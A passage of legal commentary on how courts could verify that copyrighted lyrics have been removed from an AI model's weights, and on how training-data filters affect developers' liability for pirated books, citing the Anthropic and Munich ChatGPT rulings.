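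An edit is harder for a judge to supervise, since testing the chatbot's answers can't show that the lyrics are gone from the weights. The judge would need experts with access to the weights and an agreed standard for how hard they should try to recover the text. A court could start from the measurements by Cooper and colleagues and require that the edited model be no more likely to reproduce a work than a model that never trained on it, even after a set amount of further training. MUSE-style tests of whether the model can still answer questions about a novel would matter less, because copyright protects an author's wording and not the bare facts of the plot.

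A developer that downloads a pirated book and then filters it out has still made a copy. Anthropic's liability for its library did not depend on whether it had trained a model on every file in it. Alsup similarly wrote that buying a book later did not excuse Anthropic's earlier pirated download, though it might reduce the damages. The filter's records could even help a copyright owner, since a list of removed books is evidence that the developer once had them.

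But a well-documented filter can help defend the next model. The Munich judges rejected the argument that ChatGPT might have produced the lyrics independently, partly because OpenAI accepted that it had trained on them. A developer that could prove the lyrics were absent from its training data would have a better chance with this argument, at least for a short or predictable passage. For a whole song, a judge would be more likely to conclude that the filter had missed a copy.
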